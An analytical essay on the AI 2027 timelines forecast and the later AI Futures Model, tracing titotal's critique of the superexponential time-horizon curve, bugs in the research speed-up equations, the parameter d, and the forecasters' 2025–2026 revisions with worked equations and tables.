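The write-up described the curve in words. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation. Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The time taken by n doublings is a geometric series:

t = T0 + T0(1−α) + … + T0(1−α)^(n−1) = T0 × (1 − (1−α)^n) / α

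Rearranging gives (1−α)^n = 1 − αt/T0, so the number of doublings by time t is n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1−α). The horizon after n doublings is H0 × 2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon, and therefore

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracketed term reaches zero at t = T0/α, where the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. For a date in 2030, the formula gives a complex number.

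All three curves belong to the nested family dx/dt = g·x^(1+ε). The superexponential curve has an ε of about 0.15, the exponential one has 0, and the subexponential one about −0.14. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore put all their weight on these three values of ε.

Here is how many months each curve takes, counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

| Start and target | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
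|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 250 hours | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 45 | 234 | 6,400 |

An AI with a 15-nanosecond time horizon could do nothing useful, yet a superexponential curve that starts there reaches a superhuman coder only eight months later than one that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from the 15-nanosecond starting point, the median moved from 2027 to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

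Lifland at first replied that a shift from 2027 to 2035 did not show insensitivity. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. He explained that he had chosen the 45% weight on a superexponential curve with a 15-minute horizon in mind, and would have chosen a much lower weight for a weaker starting AI. That is sensible, but it means the weight and the starting horizon are not independent inputs, so a user who changes one has to know to change the other.

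The same property reduces the effect of Lifland's allowance for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Raising the required time horizon from one month to 1,200 years, across his 80% range, delays the superhuman coder by 62 months on the exponential curve but by only 13 on the superexponential one. So in the 45% of his simulations that use the superexponential curve, even very serious doubts about METR's tasks could change the date only slightly.

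### Research speed-ups in the "exponential" option

The forecast also included research feedback, through what Lifland and Jurkovic called intermediate speed-ups. They assumed that AI already made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast as in 2024 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast (5.5 in Jurkovic's version). Between those points the code used

V = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^u

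where u is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder. The simulation then averaged V with 1, because better AI does not make compute grow faster, and used the result as the overall pace of progress.

The speed-ups applied to all three curves, and titotal objected that this made even the "exponential" option superexponential. Putting Lifland's median values into the equations shows how large the effect was. The figures are the months needed to go from a 15-minute horizon to a 10-year one. They exclude the extra time for making the AI cheap and fast, and the slowdown in investment that the forecast assumed for the end of the decade.

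| Curve | No speed-ups | Speed-ups as coded | Speed-ups as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 | 38 | 48 |
| Superexponential | 37 | 19 | 24 |

With the speed-ups as coded, the exponential option takes 38 months, almost the same as the superexponential curve without them. The exponential option's doubling time falls from 4.3 months to just under one month.

Lifland accepted that the write-up should have made this clear, and in December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a note that the three weights apply "before taking into account AI R&D automation". The AI blogger Zvi was also confused at first. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he explained that the forecast has two separate sources of acceleration: AI helps with research, and longer tasks may become easier to master once AI can do fairly long ones.

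The note corrects the label, but none of the three weights alone represents the view that growth will be exponential even with AI's help. A reader with that view would have to put all the weight on the exponential curve and also set the final speed-up close to 1. The model allowed both settings, but neither forecaster used them that way, and the published weights look like an even split between exponential growth and something faster.

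The last column of the table exists because the code contained a mistake. To test the speed-ups, titotal ran the equation backwards and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. The original equation describes all algorithmic progress as growing with AI's abilities, so going back far enough it falls to nothing, as if people could not do research without AI. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to apply the growth only to AI's contribution:

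V = 1 + 0.1 × 75^u

In this version, the speed-up approaches 1 further back in time. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the speed-up is 1.87, compared with 3.06 in the original code. The forecasters reported in December 2025 that the mistake in the original code had moved their model's median by about nine months.

Zvi thought the backwards test was technically right. He pointed out that a 10% speed-up so far could still be followed by a very large one, because AI agents might add little until they cross some threshold and then quickly add a lot. But the original equation did not work that way, so he thought it needed reworking. He also wanted more scepticism about how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder, how much progress that milestone required, or both. The corrected equation comes closer to the pattern he described. Both versions depend on the final multiplier, for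 which there were no data.

### Removing each source of acceleration

When titotal switched off the speed-ups in the original version of the forecasters' more complex model, using Lifland's inputs, the median date moved four years later. Another reader who ran the code got March 2031, about two years later than with the speed-ups. The reason for the difference is unclear, but either shift is large for a forecast whose headline medians were two or three years away.

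Lifland's revised models put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. He said the chance would be significantly lower, though still above 10%, for someone who accepted everything else but removed the superexponential curve because they were very confident that horizons had no tendency to accelerate on their own.

Peter Johnson, a reader whose comments led to several changes in the model, thought the forecasters were counting the same evidence twice. METR's doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.5. AI might already have been speeding up research enough to explain the fall, in which case the fall would not be evidence that longer tasks get easier. This is a strong objection to the original code, which implied a large speed-up since 2022, but a weaker one to the forecasters' stated belief in a speed-up of 3% to 30%, which is too small to halve a doubling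 time.

Something else must then have caused most of the fall, though not necessarily the growing ease of longer tasks. METR suggested that companies had begun training AI to act as agents, which might give a one-time boost. Horizons would then grow faster for a while, or settle into a faster exponential, without each doubling tending to be shorter than the last. Zvi found it highly implausible that the gains from this training were nearly exhausted, and was satisfied that the two sources of acceleration were different. They are, but a graph of past horizons can't show how much each contributed.

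Redwood Research's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* holds that 50% horizons are already growing superexponentially. It covers software tasks with easily checked results, where an AI can keep trying until it succeeds. The post supports the forecast's expectation of acceleration but, like the earlier data, doesn't show whether the cause is research feedback, the ease of longer tasks or more attempts.

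### Why this superexponential curve

Many different curves are superexponential, and titotal asked why Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen this one. They had fixed α at 10% in every simulation, though it is one of the inputs that matter most. With Lifland's median values and no speed-ups, raising α from 5% to 20% cuts the time to reach a 10-year horizon from 51 months to 22.

Lifland agreed and made α uncertain in his revision. This moved the median by only one month in each model, presumably because the effects of low and high values largely cancel. The criticism was still fair, since the spread of dates matters as well as the median.

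Meanwhile, readers had seen another value in a graph published with *AI 2027*, where each doubling gets 15% easier, according to the caption. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text, and Daniel Kokotajlo both shared versions of the graph, and Kokotajlo cited a new AI system's result as consistent with its curve. The curve did not come from the model. After titotal asked about it, Lifland compared it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that the curve was not representative.

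Every superexponential run uses the same kind of curve, even when α varies. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points to show what this excludes. The first was the forecasters' curve without speed-ups, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.39 years and an α of 8.4%. The second, which titotal called "quadexp", also had three adjustable parameters but accelerated more gently. The two curves fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave one of a few months.

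Lifland conceded that the choice was fairly arbitrary and that the model would ideally include uncertainty about the type of curve. But he found quadexp less plausible than his own curve, assuming growth is superexponential at all. Zvi added that the forecasters had not chosen their parameters to fit past data, so a poor fit was unsurprising. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of overfitting, but it also means that the 11 data points lend the curve little support and that the case for it rests on the argument about longer tasks.

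That argument does not clearly imply an infinite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the idea that a superhuman AI should have one, but noted that METR measures whether an AI succeeds at a task, not whether it outperforms a person. As long as success becomes less likely on longer tasks, even a superhuman AI has a finite horizon. The AI Futures Project later relied on a version of the infinite-horizon idea for the adjustable curve in its successor model, despite a reader's objection that an AI with a finite horizon longer than a human career can outdo any human.

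In the debate after the critique, titotal said the curve implies that, near its end, AI would take about five weeks to go from tasks that require a thousand years of work to tasks that require ten thousand. The model handles research speed-ups separately, so this would have to happen at the ordinary pace of research, with hardly any new compute or data. Zvi found this less puzzling, because he thought an AI that can keep a project going for a year has already learned to recover from its mistakes, and he saw little reason why it could not continue for two. His argument supports long horizons being easier in general, but it doesn't favour 10% over any other rate.

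The critique ends with six curves and a story that would justify each one. Jurkovic's required horizon here is 250 hours, and Lifland's is 10 years.

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The forecast's superexponential curve, with speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
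| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a 10-hour horizon | never | never |

The 10-hour ceiling was arbitrary, and titotal endorsed none of the six. Zvi replied that the forecasters already knew many curves could fit the data and had weighted several to reflect that. The forecast's three curves cover much of this range but leave out a ceiling. Even the subexponential curve reaches a 10-year horizon in 14 years without speed-ups, and would eventually reach any length. Every option assumes that the trend continues until AI is good enough, so a reader who expects progress to stop cannot express that view by changing the weights.

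### The model the forecasters preferred

Lifland gave more weight to the forecast's second model, called benchmarks and gaps, which depends less on the shape of the curve. It starts when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, by scoring as well as the best human would in eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close each gap between those tasks and an engineer's real job, such as working with very large codebases or without automatic feedback. The forecasters used a version of the time-horizon model to estimate the first gap and estimated the others directly.

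Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates for this model. They expected a smaller time-horizon gap than Lifland did, 13 months compared with his 18. But their medians for the other gaps add up to 62 months, and his add up to about 25 (all at the 2024 pace of progress). Their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, while his was December 2028. They therefore disagreed mostly about the other gaps, which were estimated directly and which nobody could check against data because they concern AI that did not yet exist.

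The superexponential weight matters less here because the horizon only has to grow from about 2.5 hours to about 100, after which the other gaps determine the remaining time. With a doubling time of three months, that growth takes 16 months on the exponential curve and 13 on the superexponential one.

Lifland and Jurkovic lowered the doubling time from 4.5 months to three partly because a superexponential trend would have shortened it by the time AI saturated RE-Bench. They also used the lower figure in the exponential runs, where the doubling time should not have changed. Zvi did not think this was a serious issue, but titotal was right that it makes the exponential option partly superexponential before the speed-ups apply.

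The model was also less closely tied to benchmark data than its name implied. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put saturation in 2026. However, titotal found that the code contained only the forecasters' own date ranges. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The fit also depended on an assumed maximum score of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit implied that AI had already almost reached that maximum, at a score well below saturation.

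Lifland defended both choices. He argued that a maximum near 0.5 made no sense because solutions scoring 1.0 already existed, and he strongly favoured adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. He agreed to explain the adjustment more clearly and thought it plausible that the RE-Bench step should be removed, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons.

### Delayed acceleration in the revised forecast

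Lifland's revised version of both models is dated 7 May 2025 but appeared on the website on 8 June, shortly before titotal's critique. It allowed superexponential growth to begin partway through a simulation, whereas the earlier version decided at the start whether a run would be superexponential. A quarter of the runs were superexponential from the start and a tenth were subexponential. Most of the others grew exponentially until the horizon reached a randomly chosen length, then became superexponential. By titotal's count, the chance that a run would eventually become superexponential rose from about 40% to about 90%.

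The change from 40% to 90% delayed the time-horizon model's median forecast by five months because fewer runs now accelerated immediately. The calculation below, again without speed-ups, shows how much the starting point matters. Each row uses a first doubling of 4.5 months and an α of 10%.

| Horizon at which acceleration begins | Months from 15 minutes to 10 years |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 |
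| 7 hours | 53 |
| One month | 65 |
| One year | 72 |
| Never | 73 |

If acceleration begins only at a one-year horizon, it saves less than two months. Zvi reported a similar point from Lifland, that much of the 90% concerns very long horizons and so has little effect on the date. Comparing only the two percentages is misleading because the new weight concerns a different question, whether growth ever accelerates, and most of its effect depends on when the acceleration begins.

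The delay puzzled titotal, because if growth is still exponential in most simulations, the recent rise in METR's data can no longer be a reason to expect acceleration. Lifland replied that the argument about longer tasks is much stronger at long horizons. Going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than going from one day to ten, he said, but it's less clear that going from one week to ten weeks is. He was not sure that a delayed start was exactly the right way to represent this.

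The revised version fits the forecasters' reasoning better. Their argument was about tasks that take months or years, and they gave no reason why doubling the horizon from 15 minutes to 30 should be harder than doubling it from 30 minutes to an hour. But the revision only partly solves the problem of the 15-nanosecond AI. By default, the schedule of starting points begins at whatever horizon the user enters, so the user must extend it by hand for a weaker AI.

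The revision moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other model. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first and 8 to the second. Lifland also dropped his and Jurkovic's argument that shorter delays between training and release strengthen the case for acceleration, after titotal showed that they weaken it. If companies used to hold AI systems back for longer, the earlier systems were ready sooner than their release dates suggest, so real progress has been slower than it looks.

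AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, reports that fixing everything titotal and Johnson had found moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. That is a delay of more than two years in a forecast that originally put the date little more than two years away.

### Whether a flawed forecast is still useful

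Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes but rejected the conclusion that the model was bad. They thought it was still the least bad timelines model available, and that publishing it let others see and attack their reasoning. The AI Futures Project argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that a model combined with vibes is better than vibes alone. The group compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which nobody expects to predict the course of the war.

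Some readers thought this missed the point. One saw a large difference between extrapolating an established trend and finding functions that match what well-informed people already believe. Matching those beliefs can still provide evidence, since the people may be good forecasters, but the equations add little. Lifland mostly agreed, and said the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. He also said building the model had changed his mind and helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his own median to 2028. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

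The critic titotal worried most that people were making life decisions because of *AI 2027*, and advised them to look for plans that would work however AI develops. A reader who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but doubted that such plans exist. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade acquiring expertise, and it is hard to do both. Carrying on as before also means betting on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down. Zvi likewise argued that people can't postpone their decisions until the models are as good as those in physics.

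This is a good reason to consult an imperfect forecast, but not to trust its median. Many plans only require knowing whether there is a serious chance of a superhuman coder within a few years. In mid-2025, even a reader who rejected the superexponential curve but accepted the research speed-ups would have found a chance of more than 10% by the end of 2027. A choice that made sense at 10% did not depend on whether the curve deserved a weight of 45% or zero. The weight mattered to someone who would act at 30% but not at 10%, and the forecast offered that person mainly its authors' judgement.

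## The adjustable time-horizon curve in the AI Futures Model

The April 2025 forecast offered only three curves, with no intermediate shapes. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, in which a single number sets the shape of the curve. The new model also predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, but most of that delay came from other changes.

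### One number for the shape of the curve

The parameter d in the model's equations appears on its website as "How much easier/harder each coding time horizon doubling gets". Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before. If d is below 1, doublings get easier and growth is superexponential. Growth is exponential if d is exactly 1 and subexponential if d is above 1.

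The model measures progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than months. Lifland told AXRP that investment, chip production and hiring cannot keep growing at their present rates, while AI's help with research may speed up progress. Measuring in effective compute separates these influences from the question of whether longer tasks get easier.

If the first doubling takes e orders of magnitude, n doublings take

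e × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = e × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

This is the same series as in the 2025 forecast, with effective compute in place of time. If d is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite once effective compute has grown by e/(1−d) orders of magnitude. The table shows how much progress it takes to reach various horizons, as a multiple of the progress needed for the first doubling. It assumes a starting horizon of half an hour and a working year of 2,000 hours.

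| d | One year | Three years | 125 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.92 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 17.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 18.9 | never |
| 1.05 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 30.4 | never |

Lifland gave about 90% of his probability to values below 1. In April 2025 he had put only 45% on superexponential growth. The two figures are hard to compare, because the 90% includes values like 0.99, which he said produce nearly exponential growth in practice.

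### The case for a value below 1

The group mainly argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. AI's time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. Lifland also kept the 2025 forecast's argument that doublings get easier as tasks get longer, because an AI that can manage a 100-year project already has most of the skills for a 500-year one.

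*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that AI might fail at long tasks because each of the many steps carries a small risk of an error that the AI cannot undo. If that risk is p per step, the chance of completing n steps is (1−p)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows, however small p is. The 50% horizon is then about 0.69/p steps. Halving p doubles the horizon, but the horizon is infinite only if p is zero.

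The two sides may mean different things by a time horizon. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo defines it as the task length beyond which you would be better off hiring a person. People make fatal errors too, so an AI with half a person's error rate would be the better choice at every length. Its horizon would be infinite by this definition but finite by METR's, which uses a fixed success rate. The argument for an infinite horizon works best with Kokotajlo's definition, but the model extrapolates METR's data.

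Even if horizons do become infinite, that does little to settle whether d is 0.85 or 0.99. To choose a value, Lifland estimated how hard various jumps between horizons would be, without checking what his estimates implied for d, and then looked for the value that fitted them best. He also gave some weight to past data, but had misgivings because his belief in an eventual infinite horizon did not depend on those data. He expected AI's success rate to start falling less steeply with task length, but told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet.

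Past data could not have settled the shape of the curve anyway. METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans three and a half doublings, while a d of 0.92 makes each doubling only 8% easier than the last. The human times for most of METR's longer tasks are also estimated rather than measured, so a systematic error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, because building long tasks and timing people on them is so expensive. It might then be impossible to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or accelerating towards infinity.

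### How far the curve moves the date

Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing d alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The model's users have reported smaller but still large effects:

| Other parameters | d | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | Kokotajlo's value, below 1 | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's | 1 | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's, with a doubling time of about 4 months | 1 | 2030 |
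| Website's defaults | 0.99 | January 2040 |
| Website's defaults | 1 | 2042 |

The same exponential curve gives 2034 in one row and 2042 in another. The main reason is probably a change in the website's default settings. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the defaults were Lifland's median values until January 2026, when the group switched to Kokotajlo's. Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of about 125 years, while Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough.

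This disagreement matters much less on a superexponential curve than on an exponential one. Going from three years to 125 takes 1.5 times as much progress as the first doubling if d is 0.92, and 5.4 times as much if d is 1. Both forecasters thought the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, so if effective compute kept growing at a steady rate, Lifland's higher requirement would add 8 months with d at 0.92 and 30 months with d at 1.

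The actual gap between 2034 and 2042 is eight years because effective compute does not grow steadily in the model. The group expects growth in compute and staff to slow, so later doublings take longer. Setting d to 1 therefore doesn't give the straight line on METR's graph, which METR extrapolated by calendar date. In the April 2025 forecast, research speed-ups made the "exponential" option faster than exponential, whereas in the new model a curve with the same label can flatten over time.

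A reader of the December post objected to using effective compute at all. In the reader's semiconductor data, performance up to 2010 tracked time slightly more closely than it tracked cumulative investment, and the reader expected a straight line over time to predict better until shortly before full coding automation. Another reader cited a study of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Changing d cannot settle this dispute, because d describes how the horizon responds to effective compute.

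The third row of the table uses a 4-month doubling time because horizons had been growing at about that pace since 2024. At that rate, the 13.6 doublings from a half-hour horizon take four and a half years, ending in mid-2030. A forecaster who rejects the superexponential curve but expects the recent pace to last therefore gets a date within about a year of Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo did not take the recent speed-up as evidence for a lower d. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought the speed-up more likely came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards for successful attempts. They could not keep expanding it at that rate once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected progress to slow again.

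### Why the other inputs should change too

Kokotajlo doubted his own 2034 figure because he had changed only the curve to get it, keeping the three-year requirement and everything else the same. Someone who believes in an exponential curve must mean something different by a time horizon, because under Kokotajlo's definition an exponential trend never produces an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. That person might also choose a different requirement.

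The model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, which depends on both d and the required horizon. Suppose d is 0.92 and the required horizon is three years. Going from a half-hour horizon to three years then takes 8.5 times as much progress as the first doubling. On an exponential curve (d = 1), the same progress gives a horizon of about 176 hours, or roughly one working month. Setting d to 1 and lowering the requirement to one month therefore gives the same date. A user who sets d to 1 but keeps the three-year requirement is also claiming, perhaps unintentionally, that an Automated Coder has to be a much more capable AI.

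One of the model's developers tested two different curves and got nearly the same dates. With d at 0.99, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. With d at its default and the present doubling time raised to 9.5 months, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044. Two people could therefore agree almost exactly on the dates but disagree about whether long tasks get easier.

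A reader of the December post went further, arguing that the case for infinite horizons concerns how METR's measure responds to better AI and gives no reason to expect better AI sooner. Even if the measure rises faster than expected, automating coding still requires the same capability. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can automate coding. This is reasonable for someone with a firm idea of what a three-year horizon involves. But METR has no tasks that long, and Kwa pointed out that it is unclear whether an AI with such a horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives. The horizon required to automate coding is therefore about as uncertain as d, and it makes little sense to change one without reconsidering the other.

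Kwa's solution was to leave time horizons out of his own, simpler model, which assumes that the share of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The steepness of this curve has much the same role as d. Over Kwa's range of values, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. At his starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. This range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, but it depends on what he called "basically educated guesses". The model also rules out superexponential growth in capabilities unless the inputs grow superexponentially, and readers who disagree have no setting to change.

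### The assumption that no setting exposed

To find out why the forecast had moved, the AI Futures Project compared the April and December 2025 models with every parameter at Lifland's median. The April version that extrapolated time horizons put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years between the first and last of these dates roughly as follows:

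| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

New measurements contributed little. About 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Three of the five years (the first and third rows) came from changing how the model represents research.

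The two-year delay had two causes. First, the old model misestimated AI's contribution between the present and the superhuman coder. About half of that error came from the bug that titotal's backwards test had exposed, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of formula. Second, the forecasters had assumed, without noticing, that research never gets harder. If AI doubled the pace of research, the old model doubled the growth rate of software efficiency and kept it doubled for as long as the speedup lasted.

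A simple example shows what this leaves out. Suppose research effort has long grown by 50% a year, and AI then doubles it permanently. In the standard growth equation, where each improvement makes the next harder to find, software at first improves twice as fast as it would have without AI. But researchers now use up the easier ideas sooner, so software is improving only 1.5 times as fast as before AI's help after one year, and 1.17 times as fast after three. In those three years the field makes 4.3 years of ordinary progress, compared with six under the old assumption. Software's lead over where it would have been without AI eventually levels off at about 1.7 years, whereas under the old assumption it grows by a year every year.

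Lifland gave a more extreme case on AXRP. An AI might be able to speed up today's research a million-fold, but it would make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they could be.

This was a shared premise because all three curves in the April model used the same research speed-ups, so changing the weights could not reveal the problem. A user could enter a smaller speed-up, but this would weaken AI's help from the beginning instead of letting its effect fade. Correcting the speed-ups moved the date by about two years, compared with 20 months for choosing the exponential curve over the superexponential one, a choice readers argued about at length. Lifland's May 2025 revision had already improved the treatment of diminishing returns, but before then the only way to find the assumption was to examine the equations.

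The new model has a parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find, which the group estimates by running the model over AI's progress since the early or mid-2010s. Users can now disagree about its value, but other assumptions remained hidden. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* disclosed that the December model had treated the current pace of progress as if people were achieving it without AI, which also made its dates too early.

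### Allowing for mistakes nobody has found

Lifland made his forecast later than the model's output partly because of this history. In April 2025, his preferred model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected errors he could not identify. By December, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. His forecast for the Automated Coder was also later than the new model's date, but he allowed less for unknown mistakes because the group had tested it more thoroughly than the earlier model.

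This is a sensible response to a hidden premise, since no parameter can represent an error that nobody has noticed, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. In April 2025 Lifland had allowed a little over a year for errors in a model, and he later moved that model's date by much more. This might have justified a larger adjustment the second time.

Kokotajlo moved every date back by one year and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He felt intuitively that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

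The errors they had found in the old model mostly made its dates too early, which is a reason to suspect that the remaining errors do too. But for milestones after the Automated Coder, Lifland's allowance for chip research and the wider economy moves the dates earlier. It led him to put AI that matches top experts at nearly everything 1.5 years earlier than the model's date.

### The April 2026 update

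Four months later, both forecasters moved their dates earlier, this time mainly because of new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time | 5.5 months to 4 | 5.5 months to 4.5 |
| Horizon required for an Automated Coder | 3 years to 1 | no change listed |
| Median for an Automated Coder | late 2029 to mid-2028 | early 2032 to mid-2030 |

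METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. The slowdown Kokotajlo expected had not yet come. He lowered his required horizon because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also pointed to the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February, nine months after its release.

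The update did not list d among the parameters that changed. The formula above gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes contributed. With d at 0.92, a starting horizon of half an hour and steady growth in effective compute, the shorter doubling time brings the Automated Coder forward by about 13 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings it forward by about three months. On an exponential curve, the lower requirement would have brought it forward by nearly nine months. The effect of changing the requirement therefore depends on the value of d, even when d stays the same.

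Faster progress also reduces how much the choice of curve matters. In the same simplified calculation, switching from a d of 0.92 to an exponential curve delays the Automated Coder by 28 months with Kokotajlo's December values and by 16 months with his April values. The delay shrinks because less progress remains and each step takes less time, even though the disagreement about whether long tasks get easier is unchanged. The choice of curve still mattered enough that, in August 2026, the group added two forecasting methods that rely on it less.

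## Three weighted forecasting methods in the AI Futures Model, and how they fared in 2026

The first version of the AI Futures Model used only time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. As late as April 2026, the AI Futures Project considered them the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. By August the group was less comfortable with them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and that disagreement over the superexponential setting could lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue, and took a weighted average of all three.

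### Three ways to set one requirement

One component of the model adds up the coding done by people and by AI agents. It takes three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding today, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. The three methods differ only in how they estimate the third.

The time-horizon method works as before. The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's annual revenue, and the forecaster guesses what that revenue will be when the developer first has an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold, so each further tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that revenue also depends on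 factors other than capability, such as profit margins and how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. The uplift method uses the current uplift and how fast it is rising to estimate how capable AI must be to do all the coding. Thomas Kwa had suggested in his February note for METR that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of dates more than time horizons could.

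Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model combines the results as a mixture. Uplift got the most weight because the forecasters had a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon or its owner's revenue. They also expected uplift to follow an exponential trend more closely than time horizons do. Time horizons, though, are easier to measure than uplift and more directly about coding than revenue is.

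These weights express how far each forecaster trusts a measurement, which makes them different from Cotra's. Her anchors implied different training requirements, so at most one could be right. All three methods here could be right at once, because the first Automated Coder will have some uplift, some time horizon and an owner with some revenue.

The weights also had little effect on Kokotajlo's date. With his inputs, the three methods gave "basically the same answer", and the median of a mixture always falls between the earliest and latest medians of its parts, so no choice of weights could have moved his median far.

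### The uplift method in numbers

The group also published a simple version of the uplift method, which needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the version extrapolates uplift minus one, the part AI adds. If u is today's uplift, D is the doubling time of u − 1, and U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, then

time remaining = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

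Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
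| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |
| Required uplift is 100 | May 2029 |

The full model implies a requirement of 32, but Kokotajlo lowered it because AI can complete coding tasks using less efficient methods than people do. Even a requirement of 100 would delay the date by only a year. The formula is about as sensitive to its requirement as an exponential time-horizon curve is to the required time horizon, but forecasters disagree less about the formula's requirement. Their guesses for the required time horizon had ranged from one year to 125 years.

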